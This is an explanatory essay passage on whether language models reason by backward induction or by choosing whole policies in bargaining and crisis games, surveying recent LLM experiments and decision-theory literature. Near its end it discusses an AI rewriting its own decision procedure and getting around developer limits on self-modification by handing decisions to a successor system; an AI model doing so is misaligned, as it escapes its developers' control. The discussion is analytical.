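The last-round result is weak evidence that the models can't reason backward, because keeping the tokens in the last round doesn't require backward induction. The instructions in this part of the experiment also didn't tell the models to earn as much as they could. And the 32-billion-parameter model seems to have based its giving on what the others gave. When Teo told it how much they would give, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in their average contribution, much like people who cooperate if others do. A player that gives this way might well still give in the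 last round even if it understood the game perfectly.

The sample prompt in Teo's appendix describes a ten-round game but announces the final round after listing only two earlier rounds. If the models saw prompts like this, they had conflicting information about when the game ended.

The study is also a working draft by one author that covers a single family of fairly small, older models. Teo points out that some of the larger models Affonso tested did defect in the last round, so the result may not hold beyond this range of sizes.

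### Correct steps, wrong number of steps

A long calculation can fail because a step is wrong or because the player takes the wrong number of steps. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) studied these two errors separately in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player doesn't think about its opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

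In one of their games, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other also gets a bonus of 24, and a player who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, so a level-1 player asks for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and a level-10 player for 50. Since each level has its own number, a player's request shows how many steps of reasoning the player took.

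A model could get these answers right by subtracting 2 each time, without using the payoffs. Zhang and Sarkar therefore invented a five-player game in which the correct choices run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on. A model is also less likely to have memorized the answers to a new game from its training text.

When the instructions described the opponent's level, three of the four models (Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro) chose the correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was within one level of the correct answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. When the task needed more than four steps, it usually stopped one step short, although the individual steps in its written reasoning were correct.

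Missing one step of backward induction can greatly change an agent's offer. In the three-turn game, suppose A wrongly treats B's offer as the last one. B could then keep nearly all of the remaining 0.5, so A would have to offer B 0.5 at the start. The steps A does take are correct, but it offers twice what it should, and an observer might mistake this for a sense of fairness.

However, Sonnet may have misunderstood the instructions. Its errors began at about the point where the instructions stopped describing the opponent's sophistication in words and gave the opponent's level directly. The players in these games also move at the same time, so the number of reasoning steps depends on the opponent's level, whereas in backward induction it depends on how many moves remain. A model that miscounts levels might still count moves correctly.

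The models did worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. Even when those choices were quite consistent, accuracy fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction game and below 3% in a game of competing demands. All four models did better in trials where their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet's reasoning did this in only 6.0% of trials, and it chose correctly in 40.3% of those and 19.3% of the rest. This is consistent with Sonnet being able to reason this way but seldom doing so, although the accuracy gap may also reflect Sonnet reasoning this way more often in easier trials.

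### When a model doesn't act on its forecast

One could test whether a model departs from equilibrium because it doubts its opponent by asking it what the opponent will do and checking whether its move is the best reply to that forecast. This test works only if the model acts on its forecasts, and Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that models often don't act on them.

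Researchers had three models play repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. The models saw all the payoffs and earlier moves. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the opponent's probabilities from a model's internal activity. Its estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked.

Playing the best response to the probe's estimates would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the three models, closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. The models also underused the forecasts they stated in words.

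Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. When the best action was labeled A, they often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when it was labeled B. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favored whichever action was labeled A.

A model like this could offer 0.5 even after correctly predicting that B would accept 0.25. Its mistake would be in choosing the offer, so neither poor foresight nor doubts about B would explain it.

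This experiment doesn't test backward induction, because the opponent never reacted to the model's moves, so there were no later replies to foresee. The probe shows only that the information was present inside the model, and that information may not have functioned as a belief. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues found a smaller gap in more advanced models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared with two actions but returned with three.

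### Offers that the other side can refuse

A simpler way to study expectations is to compare the ultimatum game, in which the other side can refuse an offer, with the dictator game, which is the same except that the other side has to accept. A proposer that worries about refusal has a reason to give more in the ultimatum game. People usually do give more there, offering about 40% on average, and responders often refuse offers below 20%.

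In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models on both games, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other side can refuse, than in the dictator game: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the highest stake, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo offered more in the dictator game. The other five (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) offered more in the dictator game overall.

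A model can pass this test and still be far from the equilibrium. With 20,000 rupees at stake, a selfish proposer who reasons backward gives nothing in the dictator game and almost nothing in the ultimatum game, where the smallest possible offer is one rupee. A model that gave 10% in the dictator game and 40% in the ultimatum game would clearly be anticipating a refusal, but its ultimatum offer would be 8,000 rupees instead of one. That offer might be sensible if the model expected the responder to behave like a person.

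Failing the test doesn't prove that a model can't anticipate a refusal, either. A model that tends to split equally could give half in both games, predicting that the other side would accept half. But this doesn't explain why five models gave more when the other side couldn't refuse. They may have been more generous to a player with no say, or they may have responded to small differences in wording.

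DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the equilibrium. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. The written reasoning that Polachek and colleagues examined addressed how little it could offer without being refused. The model also made many larger offers, which could reflect doubts about the responder.

Varying the stakes provides a second test, because a responder who refuses a small share loses more money when the total is large. A proposer who understands this can offer a smaller share as the stakes rise, as people did in the Indian experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily as the stakes rose. But it was also one of the five that gave more in the dictator game, so the two tests give conflicting evidence about whether it anticipates refusals.

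Newer models did not always do better. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the main comparison at four of the five stakes, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much more capable in general, did not.

### How game-playing programs search ahead

Computers can do backward induction very well when someone gives them a complete game. A chess program builds a tree of its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches, then works back, selecting the best move for itself at each of its own turns and the reply that is worst for it at each of the opponent's.

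Researchers have solved chess exactly for positions with seven or fewer pieces by working back from the final positions. A whole game is far too large to solve this way. If each player had 30 legal moves every turn, ten moves could be played in about 590 trillion ways. Programs therefore stop searching before the game ends and estimate how good the position is. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, makes these estimates with a neural network that also helps choose which branches to explore. Good estimates can make up for much of what such a program doesn't search.

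The search requires information about who moves when, what moves are possible, and how much each player values each outcome. In chess the rules supply all of this, and since one side's win is the other's loss, the opponent's payoffs can be worked out from the program's own. In a crisis both sides can lose, so the program needs a separate estimate of how much war would harm the rival.

If that estimate is wrong, perfect reasoning can make things worse. In Slantchev's three-move crisis, suppose the defender's program puts the challenger's loss from war at 12 when it is actually 1. The program correctly solves the game as described, predicts that the challenger will back down, and recommends resisting. The challenger attacks, and the defender loses 15 instead of the 10 it would have lost by giving in.

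Private information makes the search even harder. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent infers from it, which depends on how the player would have bet with other cards. A program therefore can't solve a late decision without considering the strategies that led up to it. Successful poker programs approximate an equilibrium for the whole game, usually by playing against themselves many times.

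A language model could leave the calculation to such a program. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 system from Meta that combined a language model with a planning module and reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest. Diplomacy has fixed rules, but in a real crisis the language model or its developers would first have to decide which moves and payoffs to give the program.

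### Training models to bargain

Developers can also train the language model itself. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate a price as either buyer or seller. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. A deal could benefit both if the maximum was higher than the minimum, but if it was lower, the right choice was to walk away.

In training, the models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. The table gives some results for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. The last column covers only negotiations in which no price suited both sides.

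| Stage | Buyer's share of the gains against GPT-4.1 | Buyer's share against o3-mini | Seller made a deal it should have refused, against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% | 0.25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% | 6.5% |

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, but they reached fewer deals. Reinforcement learning reversed the drop in deals, but it also reversed most of the improvement in their terms. By the end, most measures were within two percentage points of where they had started.

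Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scoring. A model received no points for profit whether it walked away from a bad deal or accepted it, but any profitable deal earned points, so the models learned to close deals. A different scoring rule might have worked better, so the failure doesn't show that small models can't learn to bargain.

Even successful training of this kind might not produce backward induction. Bergemann and colleagues measured profits, deals and whether the models stayed within their price limits, but did not compare the models' play with an equilibrium. A model that trains against one opponent learns what works on that opponent. If GPT-4.1 gave in to empty threats, reinforcement learning could teach a model to make them. The model would also get no practice at decisions that never came up during training, which in crisis bargaining include whether to carry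 out a threat.

### Reaching equilibrium through experience

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) argues that AI agents can come to play close to a Nash equilibrium without special training, if they play the same game for long enough. The proof concerns infinitely repeated games. Each agent starts with a list of strategies that its opponent might be using, and the list has to include the true one. As play goes on, the agent revises the probability of each strategy by Bayes' rule. To act, it draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays the best reply to it.

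Drawing a single strategy costs the agent something, because the best reply to one possibility may do badly against another. Kang shows that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An agent that gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 loses at most

1 - (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18.

At 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. In Kang's model, the agent eventually resolves any uncertainty that affects its best choice. Its replies become nearly optimal, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The proof does not cover a class of games in which accurate learning and good replies can conflict.

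Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. One version of the agent used the unmodified model, another predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, and a third used the sampling method from the proof. Kang reports that the results matched the theory. An agent that looks one move ahead can reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, an agent generally has to consider how its choice will affect later rounds.

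The language model did only part of this reasoning. In the version based on the proof, it picked the opponent's likely strategy from a short list, then a separate procedure simulated several possible replies and chose the one that earned the most. The planning therefore worked more like the search in a game-playing program.

Kang's result doesn't show that agents would use backward induction when they know which round is last, because it is about an infinitely repeated game, which has no last round to start from. The proof also doesn't establish how long the agents need to learn, so a crisis could end before they have.

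The equilibrium also need not be subgame perfect, because the proof covers only the path that play actually takes. Two agents could stay at peace because each believes the other would fight if it deviated, even if neither would want to fight when the other deviated.

Learning from past behaviour also prepares an agent poorly for a known end. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, for example, GPT-5.2 showed restraint earlier but escalated at the deadline.

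## Choosing a policy instead of the next move

The players in crisis bargaining models choose one move at a time. An agent could instead choose a policy, a plan that covers everything it might observe, and follow it even when a particular step leaves it worse off. Such an agent may be able to solve a game by backward induction, but it departs from the solution because it compares whole policies instead of single moves, so improving its reasoning would not change its behaviour.

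### Two ways to compare options

A sequentially rational player that has observed x chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | x, a) · U(outcome).

Here P is the probability of each outcome given what the player now knows, U is how much the player values that outcome, and Σ adds up the results. The other side's past actions are part of x, so the player treats them as fixed.

Policy-level reasoning begins before the player has observed anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For every possible policy f, the player calculates

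EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E is one way that events could unfold and M(f, E) is how likely the player initially thinks E is if it follows f. The player picks the policy with the highest total. When it later observes x, it does what the policy prescribes for x, without calculating again. M includes how other players would respond to the policy, and they may respond to parts of it that the player never has to carry out.

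An agent that works this way is called updateless, but it still responds to what it learns. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives an example with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program has to state the probability that the next ball is red. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives.

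The two methods agree in that example because the balls do not depend on the program's policy. They can disagree when someone else acts on a prediction of what the player will do later.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent agrees to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

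Backward induction starts in the city, where the agent has already had the ride and would gain nothing by paying. An agent that reasons this way knows in the desert that it won't pay. It can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave it there.

Policy-level reasoning compares the two plans from the start:

| Policy | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver judges wrongly (1%) | Average loss |
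|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on arrival | loses $1,000 | loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Don't pay | loses $1,000,000 | loses nothing | $990,000 |

Paying is by far the better policy, so a policy-level reasoner pays when it reaches the city. If the driver is equally likely to err in either direction, she only needs to judge correctly more than about 50.03% of the time for paying to be the better policy.

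### Keeping the promise in the preventive war example

In the preventive war example, B has the same problem as the hitchhiker. A attacks because it foresees that once B is strong, B will offer 0.15 of the second good instead of the 0.4 it promised.

Suppose instead that A can predict B's policy. The table shows what happens if B gives up the whole first good and then follows each of four policies:

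| Share of the second good B gives A | A's response in period one | A's total | B's total | What B loses in period two by not offering 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | attacks | 1.3 | 0.5 | does not arise |
| 0.3 | accepts (a tie) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | accepts | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | accepts | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

B gets 0.6 from a policy of honouring its promise of 0.4, and 0.5 from a policy of breaking it, because breaking it brings war. In period two, honouring the promise leaves B 0.25 worse off than breaking it would. Even war would then be better for B, at 0.75. If B chooses by policy, it still keeps its promise, and there is no war.

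A promise of 0.3 would be even better for B, but A would accept it only if certain that B would keep its word. Let r be A's estimate of the chance that B will do so. With a promise of 0.4, peace is worth 1.15 + 0.25r to A, so A accepts if r is at least 0.6.

A's predictions also have to be accurate enough to make keeping the promise B's better policy. Suppose A accepts the promise of 0.4 if it predicts that B will keep it, and otherwise attacks. If A is right with probability q, keeping the promise is worth 0.5 + 0.1q to B and breaking it is worth 0.85 - 0.35q. Keeping it is better only if q is above about 78%. The hitchhiker's driver could be much less accurate because the ride was worth a thousand times the payment. Here B gains only 0.1 from peace if it keeps its promise, and would gain another 0.25 by breaking it after A had accepted.

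### Refusing at a loss

The same reasoning can make B fight when it would do better to give in. In the single-offer game, where war is worth 0.4 to each side, B gets 0.55 instead of 0.4 if A knows that B would fight over any offer below 0.55. Subgame perfection rules out this policy because B would get 0.1 less by fighting over an offer of 0.5 than by accepting it, but B could still choose the policy if it reasons at the policy level.

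B can also choose this policy knowing that it might lead to war. Suppose there is an 80% chance that A predicts B's policy, and a 20% chance that A offers half whatever B's policy is:

| B fights over any offer below | B's payoff if A predicts the policy | B's payoff if A offers half regardless | B's average | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
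| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 20% |

The last of these three policies has the highest average. If A then offers half, B knows its policy has failed to influence A. A sequentially rational B would accept, but an updateless B fights, because fighting was part of the best policy given its initial beliefs.

A side under pressure can have even more to gain from such a policy. In Slantchev's three-move crisis, a defender facing a tough challenger gives in and loses 10, because it would lose 15 in a war. Suppose it instead resists every time. A tough challenger that foresees this will not escalate, because it would lose 1 in a war and loses nothing by leaving the dispute alone. If the challenger doesn't foresee this, it escalates and there is a war. Since a defender that always gives in loses 10 every time, resisting is the better policy as long as the chance of war is below two thirds, so the defender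 might resist even if it thought war was more likely than not.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same logic to blackmail. In their example, a blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish damaging information unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Someone who would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average, so refusing is the better policy. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent should then refuse even after the program has started, when refusing will certainly cost it $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, paying would be the better policy.

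### Commitment devices and reputation

A commitment device can also make B keep its promise, but it does so by changing the game. Suppose that before the first period B deposits 0.3 with a third party, and loses the deposit unless A gets at least 0.4 of the second good. B would then end up with 0.55 if it broke the promise and 0.6 if it kept it. Backward induction now leads to peace, and B gains 0.1 by making the deposit.

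A policy-level B doesn't need a deposit to keep its promise. If the third party went bankrupt between the two periods, only a B that reasoned backward would break the promise. As long as the deposit is safe, both kinds of B keep it, so an observer can't tell which kind they are dealing with.

Reputation gives a player a reason to keep its word only while it expects to deal with others who will know what it did. In the chain store game, for example, an ordinary store has no reason to fight in the last town. An agent that chooses a policy instead of individual moves may keep a promise even in the last period, when its reputation no longer matters.

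*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that modelling how another agent decides is very similar to judging it by its reputation. This may be true for A, which has to predict B somehow. But an agent's past behaviour is not always a good guide to its policy. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, opponents misjudged what GPT-5.2 would do at the deadline because it had shown restraint earlier.

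Some writers count policy-level reasoning as a form of commitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes it as something like cooperating with one's past self, and DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. If an agent makes such a resolution at a definite time, an analyst can add it to the game as an earlier move and solve the larger game by backward induction. But if developers trained the agent to reason this way from the start, the agent never made that move. The analyst then has to either include the developers as players or accept that one player isn't sequentially rational.

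### Gauthier and McClennen

Philosophers debated these ideas well before AI researchers did. David Gauthier had argued since 1975 that a person who always chooses the best available act can defeat their own aims. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he called such a person a "straightforward maximizer" and contrasted them with a "constrained maximizer", who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people disposed to do the same.

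Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts an example from David Hume. Two farmers would both do better by harvesting together, but one farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, so his neighbour has to help first. The farmer with the earlier crops is about to sell up and retire to Florida. He has no reputation to protect, so once he has received help he gains nothing by returning it. His neighbour knows this and therefore doesn't help.

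Gauthier concludes that the farmer is reasoning badly. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go as well as possible, including through the options it opens up. A farmer who can sincerely promise to return help gets help, and even after keeping his promise, he is better off than if he had made none.

*Credible Commitments* notes that a threat, unlike a promise, burdens its maker when it fails rather than when it succeeds. Gauthier's example is a farmer who shares the upkeep of a lane with a neighbour and threatens to let it decay if the neighbour stops contributing. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made it.

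Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it is rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. He withdrew this argument in 1994. Once a threat has failed, the person who made it knows that making it was a mistake, and Gauthier could no longer see how ignoring this would serve that person's aims. On his revised view, people should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had made none.

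The condition also rules out some promises that seem worthwhile. Suppose joint harvesting has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while working alone is worth 5. Joint harvesting is worth more on average, at 6.4, but the condition lets him break his promise to help if he is unlucky. Given that risk, his neighbour would get 8 on average by helping and 9 by not helping, and so refuses.

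Gauthier partly solves this by letting a person judge a general policy of making promises or threats instead of each one separately. It can then be rational to carry out a failed threat if the policy has been beneficial overall. He still excludes threats that would be disastrous for the person making them, because no policy could bring enough benefit to outweigh the disaster.

The condition supports B keeping its promise of 0.4, because B gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would have had without the promise. It does not support B carrying out a threat to fight over an offer of half, unless the threat belongs to a policy that has served B well in other disputes. An agent that followed Gauthier's revised view could therefore avoid the preventive war without starting the war in the single-offer game.

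Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) develops a related idea called resolute choice. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what it will want later and makes only plans it will still be willing to carry out, as in backward induction. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then follows it. A sophisticated B would see no point in promising 0.4, while a resolute B would make the promise and keep it.

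### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory in a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009, five months after Vladimir Nesov introduced a problem called counterfactual mugging.

In Wei Dai's version of that problem, an AI has $100, and a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. The AI ends up with $5,050 on average if its policy is to pay, and with $100 if its policy is to refuse. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing the coin land heads, when it can no longer gain anything.

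Updateless decision theory goes further than Gauthier here. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has at least had the ride, the AI that pays Omega has received nothing. On Gauthier's revised view, the AI should refuse to pay if the case is treated on its own. B's decision to fight over an offer of half is similar, because B suffers the losses from its policy only when the policy didn't work.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory starts from the observation that an agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it both depend on how the agent reasons. They compare the two to working calculators that give the same answer to the same sum. An agent that follows the theory asks what would happen if its reasoning led to a different choice, and assumes that any predictions of that choice would change too. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies, although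 they note that this makes no difference in their examples.

Their main comparison uses Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. One box contains $1,000. A second, closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor with 99% accuracy predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. An agent that takes only the closed box gets $990,000 on average, and one that takes both gets $11,000. Causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause, favours taking both boxes because the prediction has already been made. Evidential decision theory, which judges acts by how good it would be to learn one had performed them, favours taking only the closed box, as does functional decision theory.

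If both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the $1,000,000, only functional decision theory still favours leaving the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this choice has the same structure as paying the driver after arriving in the city.

### The case for choosing policies

The argument that a capable agent should choose policies has four main premises:

1. An agent should decide in whatever way leads to the best results by its own aims.
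2. Other agents respond to accurate predictions of its policy.
3. The agent's initial beliefs are the right basis for comparing policies, even after it has learned more.
4. An agent that reasons backward and could modify itself would choose to become a policy-level reasoner.

Gauthier defends the first premise with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich man who is very good at judging intentions will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By morning you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Yet it would be worth paying to be tied up overnight with a tube that delivers the toxin. Gauthier argues that deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it achieves the same result without the unpleasant night.

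Critics reply that this shows only that being someone who would drink the toxin is beneficial, and that drinking it is still a mistake. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that when the boxes are transparent, the rational choice is to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more. It adds that people who irrationally take one box usually end up richer, but only because the predictor rewards them for it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, however it reasons, and that any agent is free to take one box.

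This dispute is partly about the word "rational". A rival that has to deal with B needs to know whether B will keep its promise, not whether keeping it is rational. Developers could build an agent that kept such a promise even if every philosopher agreed that doing so was irrational.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and it will often be false. In the preventive war example, A had to predict B correctly more than 78% of the time. If B intends to break its promise, it has an incentive to look honest, so A can't rely on what B says about itself. A might be able to inspect an AI agent's code or run a copy of it, but B would need to know that A could do this. Credibility also depends on the audience, as DiGiovanni points out, so an agent might convince another AI but not a human government.

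To compare policies, an agent also has to work out which events depend on its way of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Wei Dai's proposal simply assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that can do it.

The third premise makes an agent's behaviour depend on beliefs that may turn out to be wrong. In the single-offer game, a B that starts out 80% sure that A will predict its policy fights if offered half, while a B that starts out 60% sure does better with a policy of accepting half. The first B will still fight even if it later learns for certain that A predicted nothing.

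B could adopt a policy with an exception, under which it accepts half if it learns that A can't predict it. But A could then get B to accept half by pretending to be unable to predict it. How much B should allow for this again depends on what it believed at the start. This is the drawback of ignoring later evidence, and it is close to Gauthier's reason for giving up his defence of deterrence.

### Would a backward reasoner change itself?

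According to the fourth premise, backward induction can give an agent a reason to stop using it. Suppose B reasons backward but can rewrite its own decision procedure before the first period, in A's view. If B leaves itself unchanged, it will offer 0.15 in the second period, so A will attack and B will get 0.5. If B rewrites itself to keep a promise of 0.4, A will accept and B will get 0.6. Backward induction therefore leads B to make the change.

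LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* makes the same point about counterfactual mugging. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay Omega when it asks, but would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. An AI that reasons this way has an incentive to modify itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

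Some causal decision theorists see nothing wrong with this result. It can be sensible to take a drug that makes one act irrationally later, but the later act is still irrational. On this view, the modification is just another commitment device, and B was sequentially rational when it chose to use the device.

The argument also doesn't support full policy-level reasoning. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent following causal decision theory would change how it handles future problems of this kind but not ones already under way. If A had predicted B's policy before B modified itself, the change could not affect A's decision, so B would have no reason to act as predicted. A fully updateless agent would still act as predicted. So even a backward reasoner with complete control over its own code might keep only the promises it makes after modifying itself.

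It would also need the opportunity. Developers may prevent an AI system from rewriting itself, and self-modification is inherently risky, according to LessWrong. An agent might get around such limits by handing decisions to another system. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI delegates its bargaining to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. The rival would still need to be able to check how that successor reasons.

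### Language models on Newcomb-like problems

Whether current AI systems reason at the level of policies is a separate question from whether they should. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) includes questions whose answers all decision theorists accept, to test whether a language model understands the theories. It also includes questions on which theorists disagree, to test which theory the model's answers favour.

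The models' attitudes differed considerably. Those that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential over causal decision theory. Attitudes were consistent across types of question. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a historical starting point and don't describe current systems.

Favouring evidential decision theory also differs from policy-level reasoning. Both lead an agent to take only the closed box in the original Newcomb's problem, but an evidential decision theorist who has reached the city doesn't pay the driver. The hitchhiker or the transparent boxes would be a better test, because the agent in those problems already knows it has received the benefit.

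A model's answers also don't show what it would do in a negotiation. A model may be able to explain backward induction without using it, and it may likewise endorse paying the driver but then break a promise once its rival has made a concession.

The closest behavioral evidence comes from games that were not designed to test whether agents choose a policy instead of the next move. In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round. An agent that chooses a policy might do this if it thought the other player could foresee its last move or would reason the same way, but a preference for cooperation would explain the result equally well.

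Researchers could separate these explanations by having a language model play B in the preventive war example. In one version, B would know from the start that A can run a copy of it before deciding whether to accept its promise of 0.4. In another, B would know that A accepts the promise whatever B is like. The table shows what B would offer in the second period:

| How B decides | A can run a copy of B | A always accepts |
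|---|---|---|
| By backward induction | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| By choosing the best policy | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| By valuing honesty for its own sake | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second version matters most, because a model that kept its promise in both versions would be showing honesty rather than policy-level reasoning. An honest model would also avert the preventive war if A knew it was honest, but honesty would give it no reason to fight when offered half.

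## Bargaining between agents that choose policies

In the examples so far, only one side has chosen a policy, and the other has adapted to it. When both sides choose policies, each may be counting on the other to adapt.

Suppose that in the single-offer game, where war is worth 0.4 to each side, both adopt the policy of refusing to settle for less than 0.55. A then offers B no more than 0.45, B fights, and each gets 0.4. The two demands add up to 1.10, so no division could have met both, but an even split would have given each side 0.5.

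Neither refusal is subgame perfect. After an offer of 0.45, B would get 0.45 by accepting and 0.4 by fighting. A could have kept 0.45 by offering the 0.55 that B insisted on. Each side would have gained 0.05 by giving way with the other's policy held fixed, so the two policies are not even a Nash equilibrium.

Yet each side may have chosen sensibly given its beliefs. Suppose B thinks that A is either adaptable, and will find out B's minimum and offer it, or rigid, and will offer 0.45 whatever B does:

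| B's policy | If A is adaptable | If A is rigid | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 0.45 or more | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Refuse less than 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Refuse less than 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.475 |

Of these three policies, refusing anything below 0.55 is best for B whenever the chance that A is adaptable is above one third. Similarly, if A thinks B is equally likely to accept 0.45 or to insist on 0.55, A gets 0.475 on average by keeping 0.55, but only 0.45 by offering B 0.55.

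So both insist, and they fight. Each was wrong about the other, but neither misunderstood the game or made an arithmetic error. Better backward induction would not have helped, because both already knew that fighting would lower their payoffs by 0.05 when the time came.

### Programs that read each other

If the two sides fight because each has to guess the other's policy, they might avoid war by reading each other's policies. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then picks the player's move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

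In the crisis, both sides could submit the same program, which settles for an even split if the other side's program is identical and fights otherwise. Each side then gets 0.5. If A instead submits a program that demands 0.55, B's program detects the difference and fights, and A gets 0.4. Any other change by A also leads to war, so A has no reason to change, and neither does B.

This peace depends on a threat that B would not want to carry out. If A's new program offered 0.45, B would do better to accept, but B's program would fight anyway because nobody reconsiders once the programs are running. Submitting a program is therefore a commitment device. If the analyst treats the choice of program as each player's only move, there is no later decision at which backward induction could rule out the threat.

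The idea of cooperating only with an identical program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. The idea's weakness is that two programs fight if their code differs even trivially, such as by an extra space.

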